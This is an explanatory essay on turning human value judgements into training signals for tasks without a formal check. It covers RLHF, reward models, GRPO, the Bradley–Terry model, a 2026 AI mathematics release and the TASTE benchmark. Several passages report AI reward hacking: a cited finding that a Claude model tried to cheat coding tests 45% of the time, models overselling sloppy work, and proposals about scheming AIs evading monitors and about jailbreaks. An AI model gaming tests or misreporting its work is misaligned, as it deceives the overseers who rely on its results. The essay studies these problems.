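# Eliciting and encoding human value judgements for AI tasks that lack a formal check

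## Tasks without a formal check, and how judgements become training signals

A machine can check some of the work that AI systems do. A proof checker, for example, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. Much other work, such as deciding whether a research question is worth asking or whether a plan is sensible, has no such test, so developers have to rely on human judgements. They elicit these judgements through questions, comparisons, scores, discussion or observation, and encode them in a form that can train or test a machine. The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as a way to handle problems whose goals are hard to specify.

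Suppose someone asks a language model for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number (each number in the sequence is the sum of the two before it). Lambert shows how a developer can score the answer with unit tests, which are small automatic tests of code. The tests run the function and check whether it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The answer gets a 1 if all three tests pass and a 0 otherwise.

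A formal check is a mechanical test that settles whether an output is correct. The Fibonacci function has one, but nobody can write the equivalent three lines for a research proposal. A reader would want to know whether the proposal's question matters, whether the method could answer it and whether somebody has already done the work. Two experienced readers may weigh these things differently and reach opposite verdicts.

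### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The alignment researcher Jan Leike named the two kinds of task in "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a November 2024 essay in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives working definitions. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

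These are the ends of a spectrum, and a single job often has parts at both. Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment as crisp, but acknowledge that tasks that look crisp contain many judgement calls about details. Unit tests can confirm that a function returns the right numbers, but not that the experiment measures what the researcher wanted to know.

People can judge some fuzzy tasks much better than others. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down the rule they used. Bowkis and colleagues class this task as easy to supervise. They class ordinary writing as easy too, because human readers provide a reliable signal about it. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed, because averaging over more judges removes scattered errors but not errors that lean the same way.

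Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and a poll of the best experts in 1880 would have produced a confident wrong answer. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues also count deciding which research directions are worth pursuing as a hard-to-supervise task, and research proposals depend on that judgement.

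Difficulty also depends on who is judging, since a specialist may easily assess work that others cannot. If a fuzzy task is easy to judge, it makes sense to collect many judgements and train a model to match them. On a hard task, this teaches the model the judges' mistakes, and human approval is no longer evidence that the work is correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue from this premise that automated safety research could mislead the people who rely on it.

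### What a formal check provides

A formal check defines success, supplies unlimited cheap labels, and stays accurate while a model is trained against it. When only human judgement is available, developers have to find a weaker substitute for each of these.

When a task has no formal definition of success, people are asked to judge the output, and a question such as "Which proposal is better?" leaves them to decide what "better" means. Lambert gives the example of a short explanation of opportunity cost, which a judge has to mark for clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness with no definitive right answer to compare it with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. People produce them under particular instructions, within a culture and often in a hurry. They may favour a longer response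 because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong. Success is still specified, but by the wording of the instructions, the choice of judges and the judges' unwritten standards. Values are harder to specify here in large part because nobody can read that specification on the page and inspect it.

Developers can't collect unlimited human judgements, so they collect a small number of expensive ones and use a model to extend them to new outputs. A unit test costs almost nothing to run, so developers can repeat it millions of times. Lambert estimates that collecting human preferences well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and old judgements lose value because the most useful ones concern outputs from the model currently in training. The difficulty of scoring also affects testing. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on how to measure AI ability, points out that benchmarks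 over-represent tasks that are convenient to score, and so tend to overestimate what models can do. One of its remedies is to ask the maintainers of a software project whether they would merge an AI-written change, but every label then takes up maintainers' time.

The hardest property of a formal check to replace is its reliability under the pressure of training, which pushes a model to increase its reward. If a proof checker supplies the reward, the model can increase it only by producing more valid proofs. If the reward comes from a model of human approval, it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving, or while worsening, the thing it stands for. A proxy can be accurate on the outputs that people actually compared and badly wrong on others, and training favours high-scoring outputs even where the proxy is wrong.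 Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that models fitted to preferences tend to rely on superficial features such as response length, formatting quirks and the biases of individual annotators.

Lambert cites a demonstration by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a separate scoring model to each half, and trained a language model against one of the two scorers. After about 150,000 training samples, the language model kept improving on the scorer used in training but not on the other. Lambert thinks RLHF can never fully solve such over-optimisation. It is also difficult to notice on hard-to-supervise tasks because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, optimising for approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI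 safety organisation Redwood Research, describes something like this in everyday use, with models overselling their work and making sloppy or incomplete output look good, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

Unit tests are a middle case, leaving far more room for cheating than a proof checker does. A function that stored only the answers for inputs 0, 1 and 10 would pass all three Fibonacci tests. Bowkis and colleagues quote a figure from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. Lambert therefore seems too generous in considering models robust to over-optimisation in domains with such tests.

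When developers use a learned proxy, they penalise drift and update the proxy. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the model it started as. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a language model in mathematics, warns that an old scoring model may no longer suffice as the model it supervises changes, and describes retraining the scorer on newer outputs with 10% of the older data mixed in. Both measures limit how far the model can move from the region where the proxy was roughly right, but neither makes the proxy correct.

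### Reinforcement learning and the group-relative method

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, it measures the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. At first it chooses at random. Over many attempts, the training procedure raises the probability of choices that led to more reward, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The rule that links each temperature to a choice is called the policy.

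For a language model, the policy is the model itself. A prompt plays the part of the room temperature, a complete response plays the part of the switch, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end, for the response as a whole. This raises a practical problem. A reward of 0.6 might be a triumph on a difficult prompt and a poor showing on an easy one, so the training procedure needs a baseline. An older and still common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes the baseline from the policy's own other attempts:

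1. Sample a group of responses to the same prompt from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
2. Give each response a reward $r_i$.
3. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the response's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}) / \text{std}$.
4. Adjust the policy so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how much any one update can change, and repeat with new samples.

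If a model makes eight attempts at the Fibonacci function and two pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58, so the policy shifts towards whatever the two passing attempts had in common. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

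Suppose a judge, meaning a person or model that compares or scores outputs as wholes, gives four research proposals marks of 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of ten. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Four poor proposals with marks of 2, 3, 3 and 4 get the same advantages, because only relative standing within the group counts. Marks of 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.2 also give the same advantages, though the spread may be only noise in the judging. A formal check never produces a group like this last one, since it returns the same verdict for equally correct answers. Fuzzy scores nearly always have some spread, and the division in step 3 scales even a small spread up to the same size as a large one.

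Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division. Its inventors did this for a different reason, which is that dividing gives extra weight to questions the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Dropping the division is a drawback on crisp tasks, where a question with one success in many attempts may be the most instructive. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, adds that how informative the advantage is depends on the group's size and how diverse its rewards are.

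GRPO works with any source of rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained scoring model, even though the subject was mathematics, and the policy's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a competition-level set. The training set held about 144,000 questions. At 64 responses each, one pass produces some 9.2 million outputs, and a person scoring one a minute would need roughly 77 working years to finish. Any method of this kind that relies on human judgement therefore needs a machine to score outputs in place of people.

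### From comparisons to scores

That machine is often a reward model, which is a language model that developers modify to output a single number and then fit to a limited set of human judgements. Most of those judgements are pairwise comparisons, in which someone says which of two outputs is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual reason, that people can often compare outputs more easily and reliably than they can assign a number.

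Comparisons are not yet scores, and the standard bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every output a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap brings the higher-scoring proposal's probability of winning closer to 1. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from a win rate. If proposal A beats proposal B in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap $r_A - r_B$ is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.10. If B beats a third proposal, C, equally often, that gap is also 1.10. A's score is then 2.20 above C's, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

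To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The average loss is lowest when the predicted and observed rates agree. If A wins three times in four, this happens at a gap of 1.10, where the average loss is 0.56. A gap of zero gives 0.69, and an overconfident gap of 3 gives 0.80 because the one comparison in four that A loses adds a large penalty.

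Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so the scores don't show whether A is a good proposal or merely the least bad of three. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a reward model is a proxy, not an absolute measure, and that its score reflects whatever the annotators were responding to in the kinds of output they happened to see.

The 90% prediction rests on strong assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive, a single scale determines them, only differences on that scale matter, and preferences don't depend on who the annotator is. Under these assumptions, judges share one scale and disagree only through random error.

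*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test of whether comparisons fit a single scale. The test expresses each result as log odds and adds them up around a loop, from A to B to C and back to A. If one set of scores underlies the comparisons, the sum is zero. In the example, the steps from A to B and from B to C contribute 1.10 each, so the step from C back to A has to be −2.20. If people who compare A with C prefer A only 60% of the time, that step is −0.41 and the sum is 1.79, so no set of scores can reproduce the three results. This can easily happen with research proposals if novelty decides one comparison and feasibility the next. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes outright cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, to such shifts in the dominant attribute. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* finds that the sum is also generally nonzero when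 judges attend more closely to some pairs than to others.

However, passing the test does not guarantee that the scores reflect quality. A steady preference for familiar formats or concise answers also fits a single scale. It produces consistent scores that still rank a neat, weak proposal above a better one whenever the difference in format outweighs the difference in substance.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that disagreement between judges is noise. A 75% win rate for A could mean that every judge leans towards A but wavers, or that three quarters of the judges always choose A and the rest always choose B, for reasons they would defend. The model assigns the same gap of 1.10 in both cases. If each judge's views are firm and consistent, the two 75% results mean that A's true win rate over C could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, though the model puts it at 90%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*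 reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences alone cannot reveal which types of judge produced them, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. When the question is whether a line of research is worth funding, the minority may be the people who have tried it, and treating their dissent as noise discards some of the most valuable information in the data.

### From a person's judgement to a model's training

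Anyone who uses human judgement in place of a formal check has to decide whom to ask, what to ask, how to record the answers and how to use them. For the research proposal, they might ask senior researchers in the field, paid annotators or the funders who would pay for the research. The choice of whom to ask can change what kind of task it is, because supervision that is hard for one group may be easy for another.

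The choice of question matters almost as much. Asking someone to choose between two proposals yields a stated preference, which is what they say they prefer at that moment and may differ from what they would choose in practice or endorse on reflection. Lambert notes that even the way an interface displays the options influences the answer. Asking for reasons takes longer but reveals considerations that a choice alone does not.

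How a judgement is recorded determines how much of that is kept. A dataset of winners and losers omits the reasons, and unless it also stores who judged what, nobody can later tell one judge's wavering from disagreement between judges. A critique records the reasons by describing in prose what is wrong or missing in an output. A rubric turns them into a list of criteria, often weighted, and a model called a grader decides whether an output meets each one. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a formal check is a rubric with one criterion, tested mechanically. Rubrics and checks can therefore feed the same training procedure.

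Finally, developers can use the encoded judgements to test a model or to train it. A modestly flawed proxy for human judgement may rank finished models acceptably, because none of them was trained to score well on it. When the same proxy supplies the reward, the model makes millions of attempts during training, and those that score well because of the proxy's flaws are reinforced.

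## Mathematics in 2026: proofs can be checked, their worth cannot

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, all produced by one unreleased model. Mathematics has an unusually strict formal check, so a computer could confirm many of the proofs before anyone had read them, but it could not confirm that the problems were worth solving. Mathematicians argued for the rest of the autumn about the worth of the checked proofs, since their correctness was already settled.

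### What Lean decides

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A user can write a formal statement in a Lean file, for example that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and try to prove it there. If Lean's proof checker accepts the proof, readers can know that the formal statement is true without trusting the author or understanding the argument.

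Someone still has to translate the question mathematicians care about into a formal statement, and Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful. The example about even numbers is Goldbach's conjecture. If the translator left out the words "greater than 2", the formal statement would be false, since 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would correctly accept a very short disproof of that statement, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be unresolved.

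The risk of such slips depends on the statement. One of the October manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. The manuscript proves the weaker result that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Its proof takes 199 pages, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the Lean statement takes only nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. A specialist can read nine lines and confirm that they state the right theorem. Vetting takes much longer when a statement depends on definitions written specially for it, because an error in any of them changes what the proof proves.

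Lean cannot assess whether a theorem matters. It checks a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 by the same rules as a proof of the zeta theorem.

### The release of 6 October

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. On 21 September, its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, as well as the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. The full release followed two weeks later. OpenAI's accompanying statement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, put the computing used for an average result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

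The model produced results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it received. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted 63% of these 372 problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), puts the share at about 60%, but it counts the 372 groups into which OpenAI sorted the manuscripts, each of which may contain several.

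Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Some of the results also depend on one another. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other results from the same release. Its answer is established only if all three proofs hold.

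### What the advisory group asked for

A week before the release, a group of nine mathematicians set out how AI companies should publish such work. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. Members take no payment from AI companies. Hairer (2026), a member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

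AGMAI surveyed mathematicians, received over 600 replies and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. Since it expected them to continue, it also listed what they should do with the results. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should publish it and give talks on it in the usual way. For proofs that nobody understands yet, the group made more detailed requests, most of which OpenAI met only in part.

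| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, arguing that the tests help it develop tools for science |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published both for ten results |
| Give the time taken and the estimated cost | Published estimates of computing in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean certificates for about 42% |
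| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking for alternatives |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | Published the number of attempts, but did not explain the choice in its announcement |
| Fund the work of understanding the proofs | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |

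The request about choosing problems matters most for judging worth. A 9% success rate could come from a superb mathematician attempting the hardest questions in every field, or from a moderately able one attempting small, neglected questions. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, and nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from harder problems without knowing how it assembled each list. Choosing the problems was itself a judgement about what deserved an answer, and the Lean certificates do not verify that judgement.

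### A ranking made by language models

Leech and colleagues also report that the release contains results on 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, a count that seems to measure importance. The list comes from a website separate from OpenAI, and ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) explains how language models produced it. The models compare problems two at a time, and a statistical procedure combines their judgements into one ranking, much as the Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. Comparing every pair among the 1,273 candidate problems once would take about 810,000 judgements, which helps explain why ProofAtlas used language models.

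ProofAtlas gives full weight to judge models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.95 to those in the GLM family and 0.90 to those from DeepSeek. It describes these weights as modelling choices, not measurements of accuracy. To estimate uncertainty, it refitted the ranking 1,000 times on resampled sets of comparisons, which shows how much a problem's rank depends on the particular comparisons in the data. But if all the models overrate famous problems, those problems will rank too high in every refit.

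They have some reason to, because the criteria include scholarly and historical fame as well as a solution's significance, reach across fields and practical impact. Fame largely reflects what earlier mathematicians found important, so a ranking that includes it may be a reasonable summary of the profession's past judgement. ProofAtlas says that the list is not an expert consensus. To find out how close it comes to one, somebody would have to ask mathematicians in each field to judge a sample of the same pairs, and measure how often they agree with the models and with each other. The figure of 90 therefore means that OpenAI's model wholly or partly solved many problems that other language models rated as important.

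### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September, before the release, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists made the strongest objection to counting solved problems, arguing that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

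Counting solved problems used to be a fair proxy for mathematical progress because of how people solve them. A famous problem stayed open because existing ideas were not enough to solve it, so whoever solved it had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed the proof, simplified it and connected it to what they knew, until it was fit for a textbook. The medallists said that AI companies now use the count as a benchmark and announce solutions in a rush that leaves no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work.

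This resembles reward hacking, except that the proofs Lean accepts are valid. Having a valid proof may no longer mean that someone has understood something new, and no improvement to the checker can fix that.

How far it has failed is less clear. Leech and colleagues found that 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which can settle a question without explaining much. Most of the others are general proofs, with arguments that people can study. The zeta manuscript introduces a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers survive a series of exclusions. Four other manuscripts in the release cite it, and further work building on it appeared within days. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) went further than this evidence allows when it flatly rejected the claim that the release advances the subject.

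The medallists made the more careful claim that ideas conceived by AI would never become fully alive without mathematicians willing to develop them, which makes the shortage one of readers. A mathematician who spends a month on each manuscript would need 60 years to get through 722. The medallists also warned that mass production could destroy fertile ground. They offered no measurements to support this forecast, but they described how it might happen. Supervisors often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. A student can still learn from a problem that a machine has solved, but can no longer publish the first solution. Whether the problem still works as training depends on what else universities are willing to reward.

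### What the profession rewarded

Marcus Zibrowius, a mathematician in Düsseldorf, wrote *Disgusted by AI?* (2026) two weeks after the declaration. He calls the picture of mathematics as a community of shared understanding a fairy tale, and says "our values have always been about who got there first". He argues that AI companies have taken this existing culture to its extreme, and that mathematicians are disgusted because they now see it clearly.

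Much of his evidence is about how mathematicians behave. A mathematician can get a job by being first to prove a theorem, but is merely applauded for explaining an old one. Mathematicians applying for grants promise new results, not easier-to-follow proofs of known ones. He describes an eminent colleague who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction obtained from an AI model, fearing that anyone else who asked the model would get the same answer.

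These are one person's observations, but David Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, described the same pattern in his own career some months earlier. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls one of his best theorems shockingly easy to prove. The difficult part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He never submitted the paper containing it to a journal, but other mathematicians recognised its value, citing it dozens of times and using its language in a 700-page book. Bessis used one of the paper's definitions to settle a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, and it was this hard proof that permanently raised his standing.

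Bessis's case weakens the medallists' account of the past. If the profession had rewarded proofs only because they indicated insight, it should also have rewarded insights that were easy to prove and better explanations of old theorems. The profession used proofs as a proxy for insight, and this proxy missed valuable work well before AI began to exploit it.

Zibrowius goes too far, though, in inferring what mathematicians value from these rewards. The declaration is a stated preference and a hiring decision is observed behaviour, and either can mislead. People competing for a few jobs will race to be first even if they would all prefer to be judged on something else. A hiring committee can also establish who proved a theorem first much more easily than it can agree on whose definitions will matter in twenty years, so committees had the same reason to count theorems that developers have to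 use unit tests. Zibrowius also quotes the Leiden declaration, an earlier statement of mathematical values, which holds that results belong to specific authors who take credit for them and responsibility for their correctness. He reads this as saying that only priority matters, but a profession that didn't care who came first would still need a rule about who answers for a proof.

Some mathematicians now want to change what the profession rewards. At a Harvard meeting on 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry concluded that the relative merits of different kinds of work are changing quickly and that academic incentives must change with them. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also recommends publication formats for exposition and databases, and credit for taking part in large collaborations. These are only recommendations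 so far, but if departments adopt them, what Zibrowius describes will turn out to have been a habit that the profession could change.

### Who decides what is important

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, agrees that mathematicians rely on a scoreboard for much of their judging, and concludes that they should now judge for themselves. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he argues that it is their job to set a new standard whenever AI reaches the current one, which critics often condemn as moving the goalposts.

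He reasons that all true theorems are equally true and most have no direct practical use, so their significance must come from the value people assign to them. When proofs become easy to produce, it is reasonable to value them differently, just as an appraiser would reasonably lower the price of gold if someone discovered alchemy. He says AI can help people explore and evaluate questions but cannot decide what matters to them, because people are the standard for that judgement, not competitors in making it.

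*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. If all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on the line at 1/2, none can lie beyond 7/8, so the October theorem about the zeta function became a corollary after about six weeks. Its Lean certificate is still valid, but the theorem matters less than it did. Importance does change, as Braverman says, but this change followed from a logical relation between two theorems, and mathematicians neither chose it nor could have reversed it by a vote.

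People can choose which facts to count when judging a theorem's worth. Leech and colleagues called the zeta theorem's significance unprecedented, tentatively rated its originality as low, found that it enabled further work and saw no practical use for it. Those assessments rest partly on facts about the theorem, but no fact determines how much originality should weigh against significance. Braverman's argument is convincing about the weights but much less convincing about the assessments being weighed.

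His gold analogy also conflates the value of a theorem with the credit for proving it. Gold conducts electricity equally well whatever its price, and a theorem that is easy to prove is just as useful to whoever builds on it. Only the reward for supplying it falls. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who made this distinction in passing when he said of the zeta result, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Braverman does say that he means the value of proofs apart from the human effort behind them. However, if mathematicians give less credit for producing proofs, that does not show that the theorems matter less.

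It's also unclear who counts as "people". Braverman lists mathematicians who care most about understanding, competition, joy, education or applications, and wants the community to decide how to blend their views. He gives no procedure, and a single ranking would hide their disagreements, just as training a reward model hides disagreement when dissent is treated as noise. Mathematicians also have a stake in the outcome. Braverman claims that a community is a credible reference point only while plenty of people do the work. This is plausible, but it is also an argument for employing mathematicians, and those who fund mathematics may want a say in how the views are weighted.

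If Braverman is right, a model of importance fitted to what mathematicians valued in 2025 would reward difficult first proofs just as many mathematicians are deciding to value them less. New data would help, but only after mathematicians had decided what to value.

### Claims of research taste

An AI company might hope to avoid the problem by building a model with research taste, the ability to tell which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. In October, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted an essay predicting that OpenAI would soon claim early signs of this in its internal model, which the essay calls Bel. In the essay's prediction, OpenAI would start the model on one problem in a mathematician's research area, and the model would then find and exhaust all the related problems in that person's programme.

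This prediction about a future claim doesn't establish what the model can do. Even a successful demonstration of that kind would be weak evidence of taste, because the mathematician would already have chosen the area, and a model that solves every related problem never has to decide which ones to skip. The October release doesn't show whether the model has taste either, because OpenAI gave it the 4,000 problems. A better test would make a model choose between questions and compare its choices with those of experienced researchers, as some researchers have begun to do with research proposals.

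## Asking researchers to compare proposals: the TASTE benchmark

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can identify which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced safety researcher preferred. At first, the researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so much of the project went into finding judgements that other experts shared.

### From 93 proposals to 92 pairs

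Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have motivated each proposal. They then added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, leaving 45, which they call prompts. One prompt is about how to anticipate attacks that a scheming AI might devise against its monitors but that no test has covered.

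Opus 4.6 then drafted 80 proposals for each prompt. Language models cut each set to three, partly by favouring drafts that resembled the human-written proposals, and edited those to 200–250 words. This produced 135 proposals. One proposal for the prompt about monitors would test whether a model gains anything useful to an attacker by running inside the monitoring system, where it can notice side effects such as delays. It would compare attackers who know only the written protocol with attackers who have also seen records of earlier runs.

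Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. Each researcher read the prompt's three proposals side by side, scored each one overall from 1 to 5, and stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. A 1 meant a typical language model idea, a 3 meant something a junior research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 meant the work of a full-time alignment researcher. They had 90 minutes for five prompts, or six minutes per proposal. The four researchers then split into two pairs, spent an hour per five prompts discussing their disagreements, and revised their own scores.

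Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if the same researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different prompts, because every score used the same scale. These criteria left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances reduced the total to 92 pairs, 18 with a shared prompt and 74 with different prompts.

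### One disagreement, step by step

One recorded discussion was about jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training. One researcher ranked proposal A first with strong confidence, and her partner ranked proposal C first with weak confidence. She defended A as the simplest first step, a direct check on whether jailbreaks leave detectable side effects, and said she had seen no papers on it. He thought A merely did what the prompt asked. He preferred C and cited research suggesting that jailbroken models sometimes lie.

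Neither persuaded the other, but she softened, giving both proposals a 3 while still ranking A first. Her equal scores can't meet the two-point rule, and he kept C only slightly ahead, so this pair almost certainly produced no label. The discussion reduced a confident disagreement to a near tie without settling whether an obvious first step is worth more than an original idea.

Suppose a researcher is strongly confident about two prompts and scores a proposal for one 4 and a proposal for the other 2. This pair of proposals passes. To check the label, Baig and colleagues draw a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. If those two gave the first proposal 3 and 4, and the second 2 and 4, there are four possible draws. The first proposal scores higher in two, the second scores higher in one, and the other is a tie, which doesn't count, so agreement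 on this pair is two in three.

### What the agreement figures measure

Chance is 50% for every figure in this table.

| Agreement | Judgements compared | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | All confidence levels, before discussion, proposals for the same prompt | 328 comparisons |
| 68% | Strong confidence, after discussion, proposals for the same prompt | 58 comparisons |
| 77% | Final benchmark labels against scores drawn separately for each proposal | 85 of 92 pairs |
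| 83% | Final benchmark labels against another researcher who had scored both proposals | 50 of 92 pairs |

An agreement rate of 53% means one expert's preference gives almost no information about another's. Agreement this low can also make other results impossible to interpret. In a side study without discussion or confidence ratings, reviewers preferred the model-written proposals to human-written ones about half the time. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the reviewers also agreed with each other only about half the time. Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise.

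The 83% is the more usual kind of measurement, but it covers little more than half the benchmark. The 77% covers nearly all of it and probably understates agreement slightly, because it combines scores from people who may use the scale differently. But there are also reasons to think 77% is too high. Baig and colleagues tested their filters on the same ratings that produced the figure. Without the four most repeated proposals, 52 pairs remain, and agreement on them is about 70%. They also left out ratings they had collected on 24 more prompts, because agreement was much lower. For those prompts, they generated proposals slightly differently and used only four of the ten researchers.

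The TASTE paper uses 77% as its estimate of expert performance, but a judge could score higher. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and the person who supplied the label and the person checking it are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so each must be right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A perfect judge would therefore match 87% of the labels. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, as they do on hard-to-supervise tasks, they are right less than 87% of the time.

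### Whether discussion helped

Discussion might correct misreadings, or it might let the more forceful partner win. The benchmark's design offers some protection against the second possibility, because it compares each judgement with those of two researchers who weren't in that conversation. A researcher who gives in to a partner will agree more with that partner, but has no particular reason to agree more with the other pair. Confident researchers' scores produced 59% agreement alone, 57% when averaged with their partners' scores, and 68% after discussion, so pooling opinions doesn't explain the gain either.

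These figures are less impressive when the judgements that the filter removed are included. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell after discussion, from 53% to 49%. It fell from 56% to 46% for weak-confidence judgements and from 49% to 42% for medium. Agreement rose only for strong-confidence judgements, and with so few comparisons the nine-point gain is about the size of its standard error. Discussion most plausibly helped researchers learn which of their opinions deserved confidence, but there is no sign that it brought their opinions closer together in general.

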